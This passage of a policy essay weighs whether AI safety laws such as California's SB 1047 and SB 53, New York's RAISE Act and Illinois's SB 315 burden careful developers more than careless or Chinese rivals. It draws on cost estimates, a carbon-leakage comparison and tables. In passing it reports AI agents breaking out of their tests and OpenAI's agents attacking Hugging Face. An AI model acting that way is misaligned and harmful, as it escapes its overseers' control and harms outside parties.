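In 2024 California nearly passed a law that would have tested this. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Mowshowitz explains in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill also covered anyone who spent $10 million or more on further training of such a model. Apart from a few protections for whistleblowers, it did not apply to smaller developers.

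Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training a model and build in a way to shut it down, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. They would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent it. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, adds that they would have had to keep the test results for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The California Legislature's bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required an independent audit every year from 2026.

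OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter for the federal government, and that states would compete with it for the few people who understand the risks. He also argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

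Kwon did not claim that the bill would slow OpenAI more than its rivals. He wrote that a federal framework would help America keep its advantage over China. But a federal law with the same duties as the bill would burden OpenAI just as much against a Chinese competitor, except that OpenAI and its domestic rivals would have one set of rules to follow instead of several.

The prediction that companies would leave is weaker. Wiener answered that the bill required laboratories to do only what they had already promised, and that it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. A company would therefore not have escaped the bill by moving its head office to Texas. Lofgren's other possibility, that companies would withhold their models, is more realistic. In July 2024, Meta said it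 would not release its next multimodal model in the European Union because the rules there were unpredictable. Europeans lost access to the model, but Meta could still develop it.

Anthropic (2024) had already written to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found it a "reasonable burden" for anyone able to train a covered model. It mainly objected that the state could sue a developer for having an inadequate protocol before any harm had happened. A new agency with no experience of building frontier models would advise on what counted as adequate, and Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the agency would be wrong.

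This is the best version of premise 4 for a domestic rule. Anthropic's leaders spent months on their policy and still found many ambiguities when they first used it. If an agency required different tests, the company would have to run those too, as in the second and third rows of the table. Even so, a rival that obeyed the law would have at least as much extra work. Anthropic's complaint was mostly that the rules might achieve little, which concerns the direct gain in premise 5.

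Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, while letting them decide what it contained. After a catastrophe, a court could consider the protocol's quality in deciding whether the company was liable. Careful developers could comply at little cost, but so could a careless one, by publishing a weak plan and hoping nothing went wrong. A company can't pay for damage that far exceeds what it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest dangers.

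Legislators adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August, the day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei, who signed Anthropic's letter, expected a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". He also pointed out that some companies had no such safety policy, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests. Anthropic, which considered itself the careful developer, therefore expected that some of its rivals would have to change more than it would to comply.

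Other companies' positions don't follow this pattern neatly. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. But Musk supported the bill, and his company xAI later failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

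### The laws that did pass

The California Legislature passed a lighter law the following year, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53. It concerns risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, explains that the law requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and that it protects whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

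New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (Salib, 2025) describes the version the legislature passed in June 2025. It covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training and required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that would kill over 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes. These brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

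Both laws now apply their main duties to companies with $500 million or more in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. A company at that threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. A careless developer could easily afford the fine, though it might worry more about the publicity. The low penalties make the burden more uneven, because a company that doesn't take the law seriously may pay much less than one that complies fully.

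Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, groups it with SB 53 and RAISE as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped pass. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought that stage was over. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models like aircraft, by requiring outside testing and blocking releases when necessary.

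Opponents often warn that small safety rules lead to larger ones, and Anthropic's own requests give them some support. The company told Newsom in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and less than two years later, it asked for some. But the models had also become far more dangerous in that time.

### Signs of cost since SB 53

SB 53 has been in effect for nearly a year, since January 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have left San Francisco. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 13 points a year between December 2025 and June 2026, not clearly slower than the earlier rate of 15. When companies delayed models in 2026, they gave reasons other than SB 53, such as weak security or agents that had broken out of their tests.

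The politicians who wrote the state laws do not seem to think the laws have slowed anyone down. In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, describes an agreement with independent verification.

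These laws require so little that their burden would be hard to detect. A 1% slowdown over six months would delay progress by less than two days. The record since January is therefore evidence against the prediction that companies would flee a transparency law, but we can learn little from it about the burden of stricter rules. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

Europe's experience suggests that a law can reach a company on another continent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. LawAI contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped to handle such incidents.

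### One per cent, or much more?

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of what safety rules would cost America in that race. He considered SB 53, RAISE and a federal proposal by Dean Ball, which mainly require companies to disclose their policies and test for dangerous abilities. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, which already do such tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. Because a large company would pay higher salaries, he assumed the work would cost it $25 million.

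Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People who worked at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times as high, or 1%. He allowed another 1% for the rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China. If training costs rose by 2%, American companies could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days. Even if costs rose by 10%, five times his estimate, the lead would shrink by only two to four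 weeks.

He compares this with selling advanced chips to China, which could reduce the American advantage to about twofold, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. On the same scale, that would shorten America's lead by 8 to 17 months. Alexander complains that some people, including Sacks, oppose safety rules because of China but support these sales. Someone can hold both positions if they have a separate reason to accept the larger loss, and defenders of the sales do give one. They think cutting China off would only spur it to build its own chips. Alexander replies that China will build its own chips anyway. Still, anyone who defends the sales this way no longer treats every bit of the lead as vital.

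In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. He argues that safety staff affect everyone around them. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in his view it slows the business by far more than that. He also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds labs want to hire would enjoy more compliance work.

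Krishnan is right that delay can matter more than money. If meetings and approvals slowed research by 5%, a company would lose about 18 days a year, and buying more chips wouldn't recover them. But he doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and we can't infer that from the size of the legal department. Alexander's 1% figure is also supposed to include complexity and delay already. It is no better than the guesses of the people he asked, though, and some of them may have been thinking of tests their companies were running anyway.

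They also disagree about China. Alexander thinks China's leaders don't expect superintelligence and are content to follow a year or two behind while they put AI into factories and drones. Krishnan answers that those leaders could change their minds quickly, and that DeepSeek's founder already believes in superintelligence. In Krishnan's tree of possible futures, safety rules lead to disaster if AI starts to improve itself, the first country to reach that point wins permanently, the race is close enough for every month to matter, and the rules slow America meaningfully. He thinks even a six-month delay might be fine if America has a durable lead.

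The disaster requires all four of those conditions, and Krishnan doesn't give much weight to AI improving itself without human involvement. He also writes that most current proposals don't seem likely to turn America into the Brussels of AI. He advises arguing about particular rules instead of being for or against regulation in general, and Alexander does something similar when he criticises Colorado's AI Act. That law is aimed at discrimination and would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess the AI every year. Alexander thinks this could slow the adoption of AI across the economy, which is where he expects China to compete hardest.

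Automation may lower some of these costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that future AI systems could do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. This would help small companies most, since fixed costs weigh more on them. But automation cannot shorten a compulsory wait like the one Amodei proposed in November 2026.

### Four ways to make extinction more likely

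*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses four short stories to describe how rules might do harm beyond wasting money. The essay's author presents the stories as illustrations of patterns, not as predictions, and they can't all come true together.

In one story, a safety researcher called Alice suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. Her manager orders her instead to make it better at recognising faces with tattoos and piercings, because the company can't release it otherwise under an out-of-date law. The law has made a careful company less safe, which is the danger Anthropic saw in SB 1047's original enforcement. But this is the ordinary objection to bad laws again, and it doesn't support premise 4.

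Another story comes closer to premise 4. A small team wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work inside, but regulators keep turning it down. The same regulators approve huge training runs at large laboratories and defence companies, which know the officials and whose projects fit the application forms. Here the burden falls hardest on the most careful developer, because that developer is small and unusual. The essay compares this with an American environmental law whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable projects.

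In the third story, a hit film about an AI that kills everyone on Earth frightens Congress into shutting down the American laboratories, and researchers move to India and Australia. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but more countries are building it, and those countries care less about safety. This is pure leakage, but it follows from a total ban in one country, and none of the four state bills was close to a total ban.

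In the last story, Congress requires a licence for large models, which ends open-source AI, and three companies then take over most of the economy. The rule favours the largest developers instead of holding them back, and Sacks complains that Amodei's plan would do the same.

### Capture and handicap at the same time

Opponents of safety rules say the rules both protect the large laboratories and hold them back. Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on fixed costs, which he thinks would be unworkable for businesses that make many small custom models, VandeHei and Allen report. Huang and Isaac report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, called the laboratories' coordination plans a cartel, and that the investor Bill Gurley said the laboratories must not write the rules or choose anyone they know to enforce them.

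There is good evidence that rules can favour large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites reduced their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

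Whether this happens with AI depends heavily on which companies the law covers. In the next table, each company covered by an invented rule spends $50 million a year to comply.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers every American seller | Cost if it covers only sellers with at least $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $100 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |
| Medium-sized company | $600 million | 8.3% | 8.3% |
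| Large laboratory | $20 billion | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Chinese laboratory with no American sales | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

If the rule covers every seller, Sacks is right that it favours the large laboratory over the start-up. Someone who worries about China is also right that it puts the large laboratory at a disadvantage to Chinese rivals, though only a slight one.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has used both arguments. In 2024 it warned that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage small businesses, according to Fortune (2024). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen argues that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins. The two arguments are consistent with each other, but the first weakens the original argument about careful developers.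 A rule that burdens start-ups and spares large laboratories helps those laboratories stay ahead at home, which is good for safety if they are the careful ones. If they aren't, there was no safety reason for them to lead. Sacks can still object that the rule would be unfair or create monopolies, but those objections are separate from the argument about careful developers.

A developer's size is also a poor guide to how careful it is. Meta and xAI could afford compliance as easily as Anthropic, but they did much worse on the safety index.

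A revenue threshold answers most of the charge of regulatory capture, as the last column shows. Salib makes a similar point about SB 1047 and RAISE, since very few start-ups have $100 million to spend on training and those that do can probably afford to write a safety plan. SB 53 also set up a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Lawfare reports that start-ups still dispute that the thresholds spare them. They may be right if large customers start to demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

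Thresholds also create problems. The medium-sized company in the table bears the heaviest burden, and a careful developer of that size would have good reason to complain. A laboratory with huge investments but no product to sell could stay below a revenue threshold while building a very dangerous model. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 addresses this by counting research spending as well as revenue, as Quartz (2026) reports. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. Exempting the makers of these models protects competition but does not reduce that danger.

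### What carbon leakage suggests

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country charges companies for emitting carbon, some production of steel and cement moves to countries that don't, and emissions rise there. They call this carbon leakage and measure it by dividing the rise in emissions abroad by the cut at home.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. Leakage averaged 14%, and typical estimates ranged from 5% to 25%. So for every 100 tonnes a country cut, emissions elsewhere rose by about 14 tonnes, and global emissions still fell by about 86. When the country also charged for the carbon in its imports, average leakage fell to 6%.

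These estimates come from economic models. Studies of what actually happened under the European Union's carbon market have mostly found little or no leakage, though exposed industries received many of their permits free and carbon prices were low for years.

Suppose a rule drove 14% of dangerous AI work abroad and made the rest safe, and suppose the risks added up as emissions do. The rule would still reduce the total risk unless the work that moved became more than seven times as dangerous as before (1 ÷ 0.14). If only 6% moved, that work would have to become about 17 times as dangerous. A law that covers everyone who sells in a state works a little like a charge on imports, because developers who move their laboratories must still comply to sell there.

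But the risks of AI may not add up the way carbon emissions do. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, whereas a small shift of talent and money could put a careless laboratory ahead in the AI race. A country can charge for the carbon in imported steel at the border, but anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad for free. Europe also had years to notice leakage and adjust its rules, while a lead in AI may last only a few months.

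Leakage is less of a worry for AI than for steel, because a Chinese AI laboratory that learns from American models may slow down when those models stop improving. A Chinese steel mill, by contrast, will produce at least as much after a German one closes, and probably more.

### Which rules the premise fits

Premise 4 is true of a rule only if the rule makes the careful developer do something new while the worse rival escapes it. The last table applies this test to four kinds of rule and two kinds of rival, assuming that the careful developer is a large American company.

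| Rule | Against a careless American rival of similar size | Against a Chinese rival with no American sales |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and report incidents | Falls mainly on the rival | Very small handicap |
| Independent tests like those the careful developer already runs | Falls mainly on the rival | Small handicap |
| Detailed new standards that inspectors can't check | Handicaps the careful developer | Handicaps the careful developer |
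| Compulsory wait of several months | Falls about equally on both | Large handicap |

Premise 4 applies least well to transparency laws. A careful company already has a safety plan, and describing it honestly takes little time. Protecting whistleblowers is even less of a burden, unless the company has something to hide. The premise applies almost as poorly to independent tests of domestic companies, as long as inspectors can catch a company that cheats.

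Of the rules in the table, only standards that nobody can check put the careful developer at a disadvantage to both rivals. Lawmakers can avoid this by giving inspectors access to the models and records, or by leaving out duties they can't enforce.

A long compulsory wait fits the premise best when the rival is Chinese. In the earlier example, a rule that made only the careful developer safer did harm if it lowered that developer's chance of leading by more than 8.3 percentage points. A delay of three to six days, as Alexander's estimate implies, is very unlikely to lower it that much. A six-month wait might, if the Chinese rival were less than six months behind and didn't depend on American models to make progress.
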